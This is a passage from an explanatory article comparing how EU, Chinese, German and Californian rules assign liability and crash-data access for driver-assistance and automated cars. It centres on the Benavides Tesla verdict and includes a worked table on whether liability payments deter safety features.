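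The directive also divides liability differently from Florida law. A manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced because a third party, such as the driver, contributed to the harm. Under this rule, Tesla would have owed the victims the full $129 million at which the Miami jury valued their losses, and could then have asked McGee to contribute. It would not have owed the $200 million in punitive damages, because the directive provides only for compensation. In practice the total would have been far lower, since European courts award much less for pain and grief.

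Manufacturers can still avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. A company might use it for a neural network's first, unforeseeable mistake, but would have trouble using it for a crash into a parked lorry, which is a foreseeable hazard.

### China's rules and California's driverless citations

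China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025 without a dedicated national statute on liability. Under its general road traffic law, compulsory insurance pays first. If a car hits a pedestrian, the motorist's side pays most of the rest, or less if the pedestrian was at fault. With Level 2, the driver is responsible for the car.

Shenzhen's local regulations, in force since August 2022, go further. If an automated car is at fault, its driver pays. If the car is fully automated and has no driver, its owner or manager pays. Whoever pays can then claim from the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the crash. Under a similar national pilot programme launched in 2023, the organisation using the car compensates the victim and can recover the money from the manufacturer, software developer or safety operator at fault. This resembles the German arrangement, except that in Shenzhen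 a driver is liable before the keeper, even if the car was driving itself.

Traffic offences raise a different problem, because a citation normally goes to a driver. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn, but they had no driver to cite. Since July 2026, state law has let officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company instead. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours.

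Although the notice is not a fine, the DMV learns from it about violations that hurt nobody. A human driver who makes an illegal turn may never do it again, but a fleet running the same software may make that turn every day. The DMV can do more about such a pattern than an officer writing tickets, because it can restrict or suspend the company's permit.

### Who holds the evidence?

Each of these rules depends on facts that only the car may have recorded, such as whether the system was on, what it detected and when it alerted the driver. In *Benavides*, the car's data helped Tesla by showing that McGee had overridden the speed limit, but also helped the plaintiffs by showing that the car had detected the Tahoe.

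Such records can contain very little data. When the NTSB investigated the two BlueCruise crashes, it found that one module in the Ford had kept only two seconds of data from before the crash and another had kept none. Investigators also depended on Ford to read the data. A car at 75 mph travels 67 metres in two seconds. Data from that period may show whether anyone braked, but not whether the driver had been inattentive for the previous minute, which a jury dividing the fault would want to know. A federal agency can get the manufacturer to cooperate, but an injured worker may have to sue first.

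The *Benavides* plaintiffs had this trouble. Electrek reports that an independent researcher recovered crash data which Tesla had told them did not exist, and that in October 2025 the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Two months earlier, Tesla had argued that the court had already rejected the claim that the company withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, and that the subject had unfairly inflamed the jury. The sanctions weaken the first argument but don't settle the second, because even a jury angry about missing data must still decide whether the car was defective.

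The public has even less information than the courts. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Tesla has asked the agency to treat much of its reports as confidential business information, including the descriptions of what happened. Readers of the public database may therefore learn that a Tesla crashed, but not whether it hit a parked lorry or was hit from behind by another car. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had submitted some reports months late.

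Tesla has a legitimate interest in keeping details of its software from competitors. But a sentence saying that the car hit a stationary vehicle at a junction reveals very little about how the software works, and other companies publish such descriptions. The secrecy can also hurt Tesla, since nobody outside the company can confirm it when its system was not at fault. The car's data helped Tesla after the crash in Katy.

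Some countries require better records. German law requires Level 3 cars to store the time and place of each change between driver and system, each takeover request and each technical fault. The car's keeper must give the data to an injured person who needs them for a claim. UN Regulation 157 requires a similar recorder, and China introduced a mandatory standard for recorders in automated cars in January 2026. These rules mostly cover systems that take over the driving, so they often don't apply to Level 2 cars, where driver and manufacturer are most likely to blame each other.

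### Does liability deter useful innovation?

Tesla and its supporters say the verdict will lead to more deaths. The plaintiffs' claim that a car needs a driver-facing camera or a block on unsuitable roads applied only to cars with Autopilot. From this, the Chamber of Commerce concludes that Tesla could have reduced its legal exposure by offering no driver assistance, and it calls the verdict an "innovation tax". It also warns that jurors may see a cautious design as reckless in hindsight simply because the technology has since improved, noting that seat belts went from invention to legal requirement within a decade. A manufacturers' association adds that the verdict would punish companies for failing to prevent drivers' recklessness, Kang (2026) reports in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*.

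An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages innovation by rewarding companies that make safer products, according to Curley (2026). Both sides could be right, depending on how much a company has to pay. In an invented example, a Level 2 system earns its manufacturer $50 million a year. It prevents 100 serious crashes and causes 40 others, each doing $1 million of harm. A camera that monitors drivers would cost $20 million a year and prevent 30 of the 40 crashes the system causes.

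| Company pays per crash caused | Profit without the camera | Profit with the camera | Most profitable choice | Effect on crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50 million | $30 million | No camera | 60 fewer |
| $0.33 million | $37 million | $27 million | No camera | 60 fewer |
| $1 million | $10 million | $20 million | Add the camera | 90 fewer |
| $1.9 million | −$26 million | $11 million | Add the camera | 90 fewer |
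| $4 million | −$110 million | −$10 million | Withdraw the system | No change |

If the company pays for only 33% of the harm, it leaves out a camera that would save more than it costs, but it adds the camera if it pays for all the harm. In *Benavides*, Tesla owes about 1.9 times the harm as the jury valued it, and at that rate the company in the example still adds the camera and keeps selling. It withdraws the system only when the payments are much higher, because nobody pays it for the 100 crashes the system prevents. Those crashes then happen, as the Chamber of Commerce fears.

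Real juries are less precise. If they blame the system for crashes that would have happened anyway, the company pays for more than 40 and may give up a useful product. If most victims never sue, the company pays for fewer than 40, which is the usual argument for punitive damages in the cases that reach court.

The claim that the verdict will lead to more deaths also depends on whether the feature in question saves lives. This is plausible for automatic emergency braking but unproven for lane centring, so if carmakers became more reluctant to sell hands-free steering, drivers might mainly lose comfort.

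There is some evidence that liability affects what companies sell, since S&P Global cites it as one of the reasons for the retreat from Level 3. A regulator prompted Tesla's marketing changes, and its changes to driver monitoring began before the trial, so neither shows the verdict's effect. A single verdict still under appeal is not enough to show which effect is larger.

Companies may object less to paying for harm than to not knowing how much they will owe. An insurer can price Germany's €10 million limit in advance, whereas nobody could have used Florida's earlier cases to predict $200 million in punitive damages. But with a limit, a company can calculate that paying for a few deaths costs less than changing the design. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by capping what the keeper owes but not what a manufacturer owes for a defect it knew about.
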